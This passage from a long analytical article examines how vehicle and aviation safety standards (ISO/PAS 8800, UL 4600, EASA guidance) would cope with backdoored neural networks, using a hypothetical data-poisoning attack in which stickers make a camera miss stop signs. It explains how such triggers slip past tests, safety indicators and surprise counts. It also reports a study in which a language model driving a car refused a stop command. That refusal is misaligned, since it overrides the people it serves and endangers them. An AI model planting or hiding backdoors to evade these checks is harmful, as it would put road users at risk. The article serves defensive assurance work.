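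Tracing an error back to its cause is hard even when engineers know what to look for. Priyadershi and colleagues ran a driving model on 1,996 clips of real driving that they had disturbed in seven ways, such as by adding fog, rain or darkness. They used a statistical method to build a graph of which disturbances caused the model to change its planned path. The graph always included brightness, darkness and random noise but never fog, rain, motion blur or blocked sensors, although a simple comparison of disturbed and undisturbed clips showed that all seven had an effect. When the researchers tried to identify the disturbance from the model's later signals, they were right about 30% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common disturbance.

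In that experiment, the researchers chose the disturbances themselves and recorded each one. An investigator looking into a missed stop sign would have records of the weather, the light and the speed, but probably not of stickers on the sign, and no causal method can identify a variable that nobody recorded.

### Checking the training data

Clause 11 may be the carmaker's best chance of catching the planted fault before the car goes on sale. It describes a life cycle for datasets, and clause 11.4.3 covers their safety analysis. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine properties that ISO/PAS 8800 uses to judge a dataset: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. The paper also describes four established methods for the safety analysis.

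One of these methods, the hazard and operability study, uses guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to help people imagine what could go wrong. Applied to the stop signs, "less" might lead to "too few stop signs at night", and "wrong" to "stop signs with the wrong label". The engineers would then probably require a check of a sample of labels, which could catch an attack like BadNets even if none of the engineers had heard of backdoors.

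A rule about average label quality would be much weaker. Labelling mistakes are normal, so a carmaker might accept any dataset with at least 99% correct labels. An attacker who mislabels 0.5% of the pictures stays within that limit. Scattered mistakes at that rate would do little harm, but the same number of stop signs, all with the same sticker and the same wrong label, may be enough for a backdoor. A reviewer has to check what the mistakes have in common as well as count them.

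The checks that Abbaspour and Patil's team work through mostly involve counting. One requires a dataset to contain at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated, so a set of 11,000 images with 9,500 annotated fails. A poisoned dataset would pass this check because the attacker annotated every image.

Several of the nine properties sound as if they should rule out poisoning, but they help only in certain cases:

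- **Integrity.** The paper interprets this as protection against corrupted data and processing errors. A dishonest annotator who is allowed to edit labels corrupts no files, so an integrity check could find everything in order.
- **Traceability.** Good records tell the carmaker which supplier or annotator handled each picture. They become very useful once somebody suspects a particular source.
- **Independence.** The training and test pictures should not share information. Suppose the attacker poisons the whole collection before the carmaker divides it. The test set then also contains stop signs with stickers and the label "speed limit". The planted model gives that answer, and the test marks it as correct. A test set from a separate source, with its own annotators, prevents this.

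Publicly available datasets often lack the evidence a buyer would need. Abbaspour and colleagues reviewed three well-known driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, and found no documented audit that measured the rate of label errors in any of them. They also list protecting datasets from attacks and unauthorised changes as a subject for future research. They wrote their paper to put the data clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 into practice, so the gap suggests that those clauses offer limited help on security.

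### Targets and tests

Clause 8.6 covers the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and clause 12.4 covers the special difficulties of verifying and validating AI. The public text includes only their headings. Other papers show what targets and tests for an AI system can look like.

For the software that determines whether hands-off driving is allowed, Abbaspour and colleagues propose at least 99% correct decisions and no more than one wrong decision in ten hours. They would also require the car to alert the driver and start slowing down within 100 milliseconds if the software's confidence falls below 0.80. Similar targets for the camera model would not expose the sticker backdoor, because the backdoored model scores as well as a clean one. A confidence limit would not help either if the model reported as much confidence in its wrong answer as the BadNets network did.

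A qualitative argument could cover some of what these numbers don't measure. The carmaker could explain who trained the model, where the photographs came from and why no single person could have changed many labels unnoticed. This evidence is harder to compare between projects than a percentage, but it may be more useful for assessing the risk of a planted fault.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* lists test methods that engineers can add to traditional ones, and some would work much better here than others. Robustness tests add noise or other disturbances to the input, but random noise is extremely unlikely to form a yellow square in the right place. Cross-validation trains the model several times on different parts of the data. If the poisoned pictures are spread evenly, every version learns the same backdoor and the results agree. Tests based on experts' knowledge would find the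 backdoor only if an expert thought of stickers. The most promising method uses the model's gradients (how its output responds to small changes in the input) to search for damaging test cases. It resembles the trigger inversion that did well in the TrojAI programme, but a search for general weaknesses may not look for one small patch that works on every sign.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* describes three steps that follow a failed test: engineers assess the risk, look for the root cause, and change the requirements, the data, the model or the development process. This is a reasonable procedure for learning from errors, but it starts with a failed test, and in the sticker case there is none.

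### Tools and bought-in networks

Clause 15 covers confidence in the software that engineers use to build AI. Its headings list development frameworks, other tools, and principles for training and evaluating models. ISO 26262 already has a method for ordinary tools, in which engineers assess whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely somebody is to notice.

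Confidence in the tools doesn't help much if the data is poisoned. A training program that works perfectly will still learn the link between the sticker and the wrong answer from the examples. Tool checks are more relevant to the attack by Goldwasser and colleagues in which a dishonest trainer replaces the random numbers used in training. A carmaker can block that attack by doing the training itself, with a trusted copy of the program and its own source of random numbers.

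It is less clear where a finished network from a supplier belongs. It is neither a tool nor a dataset, although it is a product of both. ISO's August 2024 draft lists transfer learning, the adaptation of an existing network to a new task, under "training safety measures". Adapting a well-tested network can improve performance when a carmaker has few pictures of its own, but it can also introduce a backdoor, as the BadNets experiment with Swedish traffic signs showed. The public text does not show whether the section warns about this.

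### After the car is on the road

Clause 14 covers measures during operation, including collecting field data, evaluating new risks, and retraining. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the manufacturer must keep monitoring the AI system, have a way to respond to unacceptable risks, and approve any modified system again before it goes back into use. Clause 14.5 calls for repeatedly re-evaluating the assurance argument. Priyadershi and colleagues infer from clause 14 that the manufacturer needs a continuously updated safety indicator, an idea that UL 4600 develops further.

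Suppose a car drives past a stop sign and hits another vehicle. Investigators look at the camera footage, notice a sticker on the sign and reproduce the failure with it on a test track. The carmaker can then switch off automated driving across the fleet, retrain the model and test it on signs with that sticker. Clause 14 gives the manufacturer a framework for this investigation and response, which could prevent a second crash. A later section considers whether field data could reveal the trigger before the first crash.

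For the new approval, the carmaker should not assume that retraining on clean pictures has removed the backdoor, because the attack in BadNets partly survived such retraining. The carmaker can test for this backdoor now that it knows what the trigger looks like, but it cannot test for a second backdoor, triggered by a different sticker, that the same supplier may have planted as a backup. Discarding the supplier's network and data would therefore be safer.

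### Questioning the assurance argument

Annex B gives an example of an assurance argument for supervised machine learning. It is informative, which in ISO's vocabulary means that carmakers do not have to follow it. The 2024 draft includes "assurance claim points", places in an argument where engineers attach a second argument explaining why a particular step deserves confidence. ISO lists examples for an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence, but the public text does not include their content. For the camera model, they might look like this:

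| Type of step | Step in the main argument | What the claim point should establish |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The labels in the training data are correct | Nobody could have changed a group of labels without a second person checking them |
| Inference | A 98% score on test pictures means similar accuracy on the road | The road contains nothing important that is missing from the test pictures |
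| Evidence | The report of the 98% score | People independent of the supplier collected and labelled the test pictures |

The carmaker can find reasonable evidence for the assumption and for the test report, but the inference is weak because tests run without the sticker cannot support it. An honest engineer would have to leave that doubt in the argument.

Some newer methods for writing safety arguments make such doubts easier to record. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses Assurance 2.0, a method in which engineers write down "defeaters", or reasons a claim could be false. They must answer each defeater or explicitly accept it as a residual risk. "The supplier may have planted a trigger" would be a natural defeater for the camera model. Writing it down doesn't by itself make the car safer, but a manager then has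 to decide whether to accept the risk, and may prefer to pay for a scan of the model or an audit of the supplier.

### Does ISO/PAS 8800 cover poisoning?

The contents list and introduction of ISO/PAS 8800 do not mention security, poisoning or backdoors. The introduction's table of related publications includes ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/TS 5083, but not ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity. The public text therefore neither covers poisoning nor refers readers to the cybersecurity standard for it, though the clauses that ISO sells might do either.

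*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning. It lists redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (adding altered copies of training examples) as measures the standard recommends. These measures all address accidental weaknesses. The paper concludes that the existing standards, even together, do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

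Poisoning is better known among security specialists. HORIBA, which makes vehicle testing equipment, discusses data poisoning and backdoors in its technical journal as a threat to vehicle security. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research and standards, describes security as a prerequisite for safety and predicts that data will become more important to security.

A carmaker could therefore deal with the sticker under ISO/SAE 21434, formally *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). Firms use this standard to manage cybersecurity, analyse threats, divide responsibilities with suppliers and respond to incidents. In the threat analysis, a firm lists what is worth protecting and considers who might attack it, by what route, how easily and with what consequences. For the camera model, the list would include the training pictures and the finished weights.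 An annotator at the supplier, for example, might change a few dozen labels and cause the car to ignore a stop sign. The analysis is not difficult, provided that the security team includes training data in its list.

The standard is less helpful for deciding how much checking is enough. According to HORIBA MIRA's *Global Platform Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), the standard's requirements for cybersecurity verification and validation are very high-level. A technical report, ISO/SAE TR 8477, is meant to add guidance, but it will not add requirements. A security team could identify poisoning as a serious threat and still have no agreed way to test whether a network has been poisoned.

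### Two published criticisms

Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned a limit for the whole vehicle, such as a maximum collision rate, into performance targets for the AI component. They argue that the older standards do not explain how to do this for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver takes over on request. ISO 21448 suggests breaking the limit down but is vague about how.

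ISO's introduction contains a partial answer, because it explicitly leaves vehicle-level analysis to other documents. That makes the omission deliberate, but it doesn't help a carmaker if the other documents leave it out as well. On this point the criticism seems fair. Werling's team offers its own method, which combines redundant design with statistics, and it starts from a simple example. Three sensors look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them see one. If their chances of missing a pedestrian are p₁, p₂ and p₃, and they fail independently, the chance that the car does not brake is

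p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. Adjusted for the small sample, their estimated chances of a miss are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, which gives p ≈ 0.000011, or about one in 91,000. Testing the whole car would require about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate.

The formula also shows how much redundancy helps against a backdoor. Suppose the first sensor is a camera whose model ignores any pedestrian carrying a particular bag. When the bag appears, p₁ is 1 and p rises to about 0.005. This is roughly 450 times worse than the engineers calculated but far better than a certain collision, and redundancy helps even if nobody knows about the bag. The protection depends on the attacker having reached only one sensor. If a single network combines the data from all three, one backdoor may defeat the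 redundancy. Stop signs are harder than pedestrians because radar cannot read them, so the car would need another check on the camera, such as a map of known stop signs.

The second criticism concerns language models that control a car. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns a driver's spoken requests into vehicle commands. They ran it with four language models and 30 spoken commands. One model refused when the driver told it to stop. Some models answered in under a tenth of a second, but others took many seconds, which is too slow for steering.

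Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal as a problem of value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines roughly as AI behaviour that fits human values and what people expect of the system. The document has only a few short sections on the subject, and the measures it suggests include adversarial testing, an ethical framework and reward modelling (training a model to produce answers that people rate highly). Feakins and colleagues conclude that these measures are incomplete for language models, mainly because a carmaker that buys a general-purpose model has no control over its data or training and little access to its inner workings.

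ISO/PAS 8800 is not meant to provide a complete set of measures. It requires a convincing argument for each project, and a carmaker that cannot write one for a language model should not let that model steer. The gaps that Feakins's team found can therefore be read as evidence that the method works, but it works only if the carmaker notices the gaps. A refusal to stop is obvious in a test, but a backdoor in a purchased model is not, and the carmaker also lacks access to the training data.

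### ISO/TS 5083 and the next edition

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, is the document most likely to connect the vehicle-level and AI-level work. Chen and colleagues describe it as an overarching safety framework for automated driving at Level 3 and Level 4, where the car no longer needs a driver as a fallback within its operating conditions. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems. The document also builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so a carmaker can use it to link a missed stop sign at the vehicle level to the requirements for the camera model.

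The specification may also bring safety and security closer together. Simkin (2021) described the draft as covering cybersecurity at every step of developing and validating an automated vehicle. If the final version kept that approach, a team working on a driverless car would have a good reason to discuss the origin of its training data with its security colleagues. A team working on driver assistance would not get that prompt from the specification, which is aimed at higher levels of automation, even though both cars might use the same camera model from the same supplier.

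The full standards that ISO plans as a successor to ISO/PAS 8800 could most simply improve the treatment of planted faults by naming data poisoning as a possible root cause in the causal model and referring to ISO/SAE 21434 for the threat analysis. This would not help anyone find the sticker, but both the safety team and the security team would know that someone has to look for it.

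## UL 4600: safety cases for vehicles without a driver

UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle and assumes that nobody is supervising it, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on the AI component and leaves the rest of the car to other documents. If a camera model misses a stop sign, an attentive driver may still brake. A driverless car has no such backup, so its developer has to explain what happens after the miss.

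UL (2023) calls the subject of the safety case the "item", which can extend beyond the vehicle to infrastructure, support processes and off-board services such as a route planner in the cloud.

### Long lists of questions and no pass mark

Under UL 4600, the developer chooses a top claim, such as "this truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver", and has to support it. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes the standard, states that it contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, so it sets no limit on crashes per million kilometres. Nat Beuse, who was head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told Mobility Engineering Technology that nobody could pick up the standard and design a vehicle to it.

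UL 4600 prescribes the subjects that the safety case has to discuss. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) describe its structure in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. Chapters 5 to 17 consist of numbered clauses, and most of the detail is in "prompt elements", specific points under each clause. UL grades the prompt elements as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and labels some of them pitfalls. The document is 291 pages long, but Koopman says that developers only have to deal with the items that matter for their vehicle.

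According to UL Standards & Engagement, a safety case for a driverless fleet addresses thousands of questions. One might be what happens when mud covers a truck's sensor. Each answer covers how the truck responds, what timing is assumed, which tests or field data support the answer, and what risk remains. Gatik, which runs autonomous delivery trucks in the US and Canada, bases its safety case framework on UL 4600.

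The lists are also UL 4600's simplest remedy for unknowns. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), who presented the standard for the safety firm Edge Case Research, called them "seeded hazard lists" and described their purpose as "Did you think of that?" A team that has never thought about a crowd spilling into the street at a fire can learn about it from people who have. This works well for accidental faults, because many developers face the same roads, but less well against an attacker, who can read the lists and choose a trigger that isn't on them.

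UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. It treats the prompt lists as incomplete and expects design teams to add to them. The Robot Report quotes UL as saying that conformance is "not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle". UL goes further than ISO did in ISO/PAS 8800, because it writes detailed requirements and still warns that a developer could meet them all and have an inadequate argument.

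### Who checks the answers

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) says the assessor can work for the developer. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The substantive technical review is a self-assessment that uses expertise from within the development team.

The assessor's report states how far the developer has met the standard, but it doesn't have to disclose what the safety case contains. A city could therefore learn that a robotaxi conforms to UL 4600 without learning who trained its camera model. This is a weakness against planted faults, because an assessor may accept the claim "our supplier's data is sound" just because a document is attached to it, and nobody outside the company can read the document and object.

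An official example of a good safety case would also help assessors. Koopman wrote in 2021 that creating examples was an ongoing project, and it was still ongoing in 2026. Product Safety Letter lists a 27 February 2026 proposal to change UL 4600, headed "Open autonomy safety case". In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a committee meeting for 23 April to discuss proposals that included an annex with an example safety case.

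As of June 2026, the third edition was the latest that UL sold through the American National Standards Institute. Readers who want a free copy to keep can download the December 2019 draft, which the standards committee voted on. The catalogue entry for that draft, UL (2019), describes nearly all of its content as identical to the first edition. According to UL's list of changes, the second edition then revised the requirements for safety cases, risks, assessment and sensors. The draft is a reasonable introduction to the method, but readers will need the third edition to see what the standard covers today.

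### Safety performance indicators

Even a careful safety case rests on assumptions about the world that may be wrong. Koopman (2021) argues in a set of slides that developers can reach the first few "nines" of reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) by repeatedly driving and fixing what goes wrong, but not all of them. He wants trust in a driverless car to come from rigorous engineering, practicable validation, a strong safety culture, and feedback from the field to handle surprises.

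In UL 4600, that feedback takes the form of safety performance indicators (SPIs), which Chapter 16 defines as performance metrics that relate specifically to safety. Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators*, found this wording too general because teams tended to apply the label to metrics with little connection to safety. For example, smooth cornering pleases passengers but may have nothing to do with the crash rate.

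Koopman and Kane define a safety performance indicator (SPI) more precisely as a measured value compared with a threshold, where a claim in the safety case depends on the comparison. "Camera 1 misses 1% of pedestrians" isn't an SPI because it has no threshold. The threshold has to reflect what the other sensors contribute, since that determines whether 1% is good enough. If the value crosses the threshold, which they call an SPI violation, the claim is false. The developer then has to correct the safety argument it had thought complete, as well as the vehicle.

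Ratiu and colleagues quote this sharper definition as UL 4600's own, so it seems to have made its way into the standard.

SPIs can be lagging or leading. A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, while a leading one gives a warning beforehand. The thresholds in these examples are invented:

| Claim in the safety case | Metric and threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The car rarely hits anything | No more than one collision per 5 million km | Lagging |
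| The camera finds pedestrians well enough for the other sensors to cover its misses | The camera alone misses no more than 1% of pedestrians | Leading |
| The car seldom gets into situations it can't handle | No more than two unexpected emergency stops per 10,000 km | Leading |
| Mechanics keep the sensors in working order | No more than one mistake per 1,000 repairs | Leading |

A note in chapter 16 rules out relying on lagging indicators alone. A developer who counted only collisions would learn that the safety case was wrong only after people were hurt. UL 4600 also highly recommends comparing leading indicators with lagging ones, which can show that a problem exists before anyone knows what it is. If the leading indicators predict one collision in 50 million kilometres and the fleet has five over that distance, the developer is evidently failing to measure something important.

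An SPI differs from a runtime monitor, the onboard function that can stop a car when something goes wrong. Some SPI violations may also trigger a shutdown, but others show up only in data from the whole fleet. Koopman and Kane give the example of a developer who allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident could fall within that rate or be the start of a trend, and one car's data can't show which.

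An SPI violation falsifies a claim, but as Ratiu's team points out, a claim can be false while all of its SPIs remain within their limits. For example, the claim that the car stops at every readable stop sign is false if the car fails to stop at signs with the attacker's sticker, but the measurements can't reveal this until someone puts the sticker on a sign. Koopman and Kane note that an SPI can be true for a long time before it becomes false, and with a planted trigger, the attacker decides how long.

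### Counting surprises

SPIs test claims that somebody wrote down. Koopman's *Surprise Metrics* (2020) proposes a way to estimate how much the developers have failed to think of. The method comes from software engineering, where teams have tracked how many bugs they find each week for decades. If the number falls steadily while the effort stays the same, fewer bugs probably remain, and the team eventually decides to ship.

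For a driverless car, Koopman counts surprises instead of bugs. A bug occurs when developers know what the software should do but implement it incorrectly. A surprise comes from a gap in the requirements or in the developers' understanding of the world, for example when the car encounters an object it was never trained to recognise. The raw data may include disengagements, when a safety driver takes over or the system gives up control. Someone has to investigate each disengagement, because many have ordinary causes and don't count as surprises.

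Suppose a test fleet meets 60 surprises in its first 10,000 hours, then 25, 9 and 3 in the next three 10,000-hour blocks. The developer can expect only a few in the following block, and can weigh that number before deploying the cars. A rise would mean that either the car had got worse at handling new situations or the world had changed. Koopman describes the estimate as playing the odds, and he attaches conditions to it. The team has to look for surprises, including odd behaviour that did no harm, and the car should have a good record of recognising trouble and responding safely.

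This seems a sensible bet for accidental faults, but a backdoor adds nothing to the count as long as its trigger does not appear on the test roads. The counts would still fall from 60 to 25, 9 and 3, and the attacker could then put up twenty trigger stickers in one night.

The metric could also mislead investigators after an incident. Koopman's scheme sorts incidents into design defects and true surprises, and a missed stop sign with a yellow sticker looks like a surprise. The natural response would be to add pictures of stickers to the training data and retrain. This might work for that sticker, but nobody would have asked why one small yellow square causes a model to fail when it can handle graffiti, dirt and snow. A third category, for incidents that someone may have caused on purpose, would prompt investigators to look for the reason.

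### What an SPI contributes to the argument

UL 4600 requires developers to use safety performance indicators (SPIs), but according to Ratiu and colleagues it often does not explain why SPIs should make a vehicle safer. The team, from the Volkswagen companies CARIAD and Volkswagen ADMT and two German universities, set out to write down that argument. The argument's top claim is that the SPIs keep a given safety case valid throughout the product's life. This requires the developer to define suitable SPIs, collect and analyse violations, and respond to them effectively.

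The researchers then attacked their own argument. They wrote eleven "challenge claims", each of which would undermine a part of it if true. They also proposed eight "meta-SPIs", which measure whether the SPIs themselves are doing their job. This table gives some of them:

| Part of the argument | Challenge claim | Meta-SPI: the alarm goes off when |
|---|---|---|
| Defining SPIs | The world is too complex for any set of SPIs to detect every false claim | Losses occur although no lower-level SPI gave a warning |
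| Analysing violations | Staff may not find the cause quickly or precisely enough | Staff find no conclusive cause for a violation |
| Analysing violations | There may be too little time to react before losses occur | New violations of an SPI arrive before staff have finished analysing the old ones |
| Responding | The response may be late or ineffective | The same SPI goes over its threshold again after the response |

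The challenge about complexity is close to an admission that SPIs can't reveal every fault. The corresponding meta-SPI stops a developer from ignoring that problem, though it doesn't solve it. If a car crashes at a stop sign while every indicator for the camera looks normal, the developer can't dismiss the crash as bad luck, because it shows that the indicators missed something.

Other meta-SPIs would help later in the same investigation. If the carmaker retrained the camera model on clean pictures and the backdoor partly survived, as it did in BadNets, the violation would recur. This would set off the alarm for ineffective responses, prompting the carmaker to try something more drastic. Ratiu and colleagues mention lower speeds, geofences (virtual boundaries that keep cars out of certain areas) and, in an extreme case, grounding the whole fleet.

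UL 4600 also requires developers to link SPI data to the exact version of the component that produced it, and to consider whether the SPIs need updating whenever they update software. If missed stops began with one supplier's model and ended when the carmaker replaced it, the carmaker would be able to see that pattern in the records.

None of these alarms can go off until the trigger appears on the road, and the first also requires a loss. The paper presents an argument without an experiment. Ratiu and colleagues call it initial work and had yet to validate the meta-SPIs, so it doesn't show how many real problems they would catch or how many false alarms the staff of a large fleet would have to handle.

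### The duty to argue exclusions

A developer can avoid many difficult questions by narrowing the ODD. For example, a car that never drives in snow doesn't need to handle it well. UL 4600 allows this, but the developer must argue that leaving a situation out of the ODD doesn't itself create an unacceptable risk.

In UL's own example, the developer excludes snow from the conditions the car is meant to drive in, but a forecast can be wrong and snow can start mid-trip. The developer therefore argues in the safety case that the car can end its trip in snow by stopping in its lane. Stopping in a lane is also dangerous, so the developer needs evidence that unexpected snow is rare enough in the city where the car operates for the added risk to be acceptable.

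As a made-up example, suppose the car meets unexpected snow on one trip in 20,000, and one in 1,000 of the resulting stops leads to a collision. The exclusion then adds one collision per 20 million trips, which the developer can compare with the total risk it has decided to accept. The same car might exceed that limit in a city with more snow and worse forecasts.

UL's other example concerns unpaved roads without lane markings. A developer can exclude them with maps and geofences, but road crews sometimes strip the markings from a paved road that still carries traffic. The developer has to argue in the safety case that it will find out about such roadworks quickly. In both examples, the rule guards against the easy mistake of treating an ODD as a description of what the car will meet rather than what it can handle.

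The duty applies equally to a developer who excludes stop signs with stickers on them. But the snow argument works because the car can detect snow and weather records show how often it falls. A developer would struggle to find a substitute for either with a secret sticker, and the same difficulty affects every attempt to contain a trigger by limiting the ODD. The rule still prevents the developer from declaring defaced signs out of scope and doing nothing more about them.

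*Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) lists two open questions for autonomous systems: who or what responds when a system leaves its specified operating environment, and who or what guards against intentional abuse. In an ordinary car, the driver does some of both.

### Where the sticker attack falls

UL 4600 covers some parts of the sticker attack but largely leaves out others. The third edition covers the effects of inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete or biased data, explicitly including training data for machine learning. It also covers malicious physical acts by people such as pedestrians and other road users. It addresses information security only by adding some prompt elements to the Security Plan for issues that may be unique to autonomous vehicles.

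| Step in the attack | Relevant part of the scope | In scope? |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator labels stop signs with yellow stickers "speed limit" | Effects of incorrect training data | Yes |
| The annotator gets access to the labels, or an outsider breaks in | Information security | Only through the Security Plan and the autonomy-specific prompts |
| A supplier hides a trigger in the finished weights | Defects in the vehicle's software, or information security | Probably, as far as the effects on driving go |
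| Somebody puts the sticker on a stop sign | Malicious physical acts | Yes |
| The car drives past the sign | Safety of the vehicle | Yes |

UL uses the word "malicious" only for physical acts, and changing labels in a database isn't a physical act in the usual sense. A developer who wanted to avoid addressing deliberate data poisoning could therefore argue that it is a security matter, and that the safety case only has to deal with honest mistakes in the data.

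The broader reading is more convincing. UL writes about the effects of incorrect data without specifying how the data became incorrect. A "speed limit" label on a stop sign is incorrect whether the annotator made a mistake or took a bribe. The scope also includes collecting design data and managing engineering data, so the developer can't treat the dataset as an external input. For each prompt element that applies, the developer has to argue that the risk is acceptable despite the problem.

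This is clearer than anything in the public text of ISO/PAS 8800. A safety team using UL 4600 has good reason to ask about deliberately wrong labels, even if the security team has never raised the issue.

The scope includes no help with the middle of the attack. According to The Robot Report, developers may use separate security standards alongside UL 4600 but don't have to conform to any of them. ISO/SAE 21434 is an obvious candidate. A Security Plan that covers hacked software updates and stolen keys but omits annotators would be poor. Whether an assessor would reject it depends on the prompt elements and on how much the assessor knows about machine learning.

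### A claim and an SPI for the sticker

A developer that took the broader reading might put this claim in its safety case: "The camera model recognises stop signs that a person could read, including signs with stickers, dirt or paint on them, and the car still stops in the rare cases when the model misses one." The second half relies on a map of known stop signs, which the car uses to stop even if the camera model detects nothing.

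The claim needs an SPI. An average over the whole fleet would be a poor choice, since one bad sign among many thousands would hardly change it. Ordinary errors tend to be scattered over many signs, while a sticker makes car after car miss the same one. A better SPI would look for that pattern:

- **Metric:** the number of cars that fail to see the same mapped stop sign within 24 hours, in clear weather and with nothing blocking the view.
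- **Evidence:** logs in which each car compares its camera's output with the map.
- **Threshold:** no more than two cars.
- **Response to a violation:** staff look at the pictures the same day, and cars avoid that junction until they have an explanation.

If a hundred cars pass the sign each day, the third one to fail to detect it sets off the alarm. All of them still stop because of the map, so the developer is warned without a crash, which makes this a leading indicator. The staff would see a yellow sticker in every picture and could test the sticker on other signs. Some alarms would be false, caused by low sun or a worn sign, for example, but staff could rule those out quickly.

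The SPI has gaps. Temporary signs at roadworks may not be on the map, so an attacker who has read about this kind of monitoring would prefer to target them. An attacker who wants to hurt one particular passenger needs only one car to miss a sign, and could remove the sticker afterwards. Like every SPI that relies on driving data, this one can't exceed its threshold until somebody uses the trigger.

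To get a warning earlier, the developer has to measure how it built the model. Koopman and Kane's definition allows this because it covers the quality of a process as well as the behaviour of a product. For example, the claim could be that no single person could change the labels of a group of training pictures unnoticed. The metric would be the share of label changes that no second person had reviewed, with a threshold of zero. If an audit found 43 unreviewed changes, all to stop signs, it would show that the claim was false before any car left the factory, and the developer would check those 43 pictures.

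This second SPI wouldn't catch two annotators working together, or an attack such as Narcissus that leaves the labels correct. It also requires access to the records, so a developer that buys finished weights may be unable to measure how the supplier handled its labels. Koopman and Kane's definition of an SPI requires measured evidence, so that developer would have a claim with no SPI to test it. The developer could pay for an audit, train its own model or accept the risk in writing. An assessor who checks the safety case for completeness should be able to spot the missing evidence without knowing about the stickers.

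## EASA's guidance on machine learning in aviation

UL 4600 covers vehicles that nobody supervises, but aviation regulators have started with systems that leave a person in charge. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of the agency's concept paper, covers only those systems. A planted fault therefore has to get past a pilot or an air traffic controller as well as the tests.

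Issue 2 consists of numbered objectives, most of them with "anticipated means of compliance", or evidence that EASA expects to accept. It builds on EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, which covered only systems that assist people. Issue 2 applies to networks whose training stops before approval, so every aircraft with such a network behaves the same way until the maker gets a new version approved. This makes the network easier to examine, but a backdoor that the examination misses reaches the whole fleet.

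### A landing aid with a trigger beside the runway

Suppose a firm develops a landing aid for airliners. A camera in the nose films the runway, and a neural network finds the runway's four corners in each picture. Ordinary software then works out whether the aircraft is on the correct approach path, which descends at 3 degrees.

Someone with access to the training pictures plants a backdoor. The trigger is three white squares on the grass beside the start of the runway. When the squares are in view, the network places the runway 300 metres closer to the aircraft than it is, so the aid guides the aircraft towards a touchdown 300 metres too early.

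What happens next depends partly on how much authority the aid has. EASA sorts AI systems into six levels:

| Level | Division of authority | The landing aid at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system gathers or analyses information, and the person has full authority | It shows the pilot where the aircraft is relative to the path |
| 1B | The system supports a decision, and the person has full authority | It suggests landing or going around for another attempt |
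| 2A | The system acts, but the person can check and override everything | It flies the approach and lands unless the pilot intervenes |
| 2B | The system and the person share authority | A virtual co-pilot flies part of the approach and divides tasks with the pilot as conditions change |
| 3A | The system decides and acts, and the person can step in after an alert | An operator on the ground looks after several aircraft |
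| 3B | The system decides and acts without a person | Nobody watches the landing |

Issue 2 stops at Level 2B. If a system has functions at several levels, the highest one counts.

EASA's levels describe who has authority, but not whether they have good information. At Level 1A the pilot makes every decision, but if the display shows a false path, a pilot who trusts it will fly the aircraft along that path.

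### Why aviation checks the process

For large aircraft, the usual target for a failure that could destroy the aircraft is less than one in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion flight hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to complete those hours, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the software.

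Aviation therefore doesn't try to measure the failure rate of software. EASA explains that safety assessments treat only hardware as failing at random and give software no failure rate. Developers instead follow a process called development assurance, in which they write down what the software must do, trace the code back to those requirements, test it and keep records. The process is stricter when an error would have more serious consequences.

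This approach also works fairly well against sabotage in conventional software. A programmer who slipped in the instruction "if three white squares are visible, move the runway" would leave a piece of code that no requirement explains. A reviewer could find it, as could a tool that lists code the tests never ran. In a neural network, the planted behaviour is spread over the same weights that find ordinary runways. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement, so aviation loses the check that would have been most useful against sabotage.

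EASA is aware of the general problem, and both issues of its concept paper name ensuring the absence of unintended functions or behaviour as one of the main challenges of machine learning.

### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA replaces code tracing with learning assurance, which it defines as the planned, systematic work needed to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished component must also meet its requirements, generalise to new data and cope with disturbances. Engineers usually draw development assurance as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for the data and training, making the diagram a W.

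#### The operational design domain

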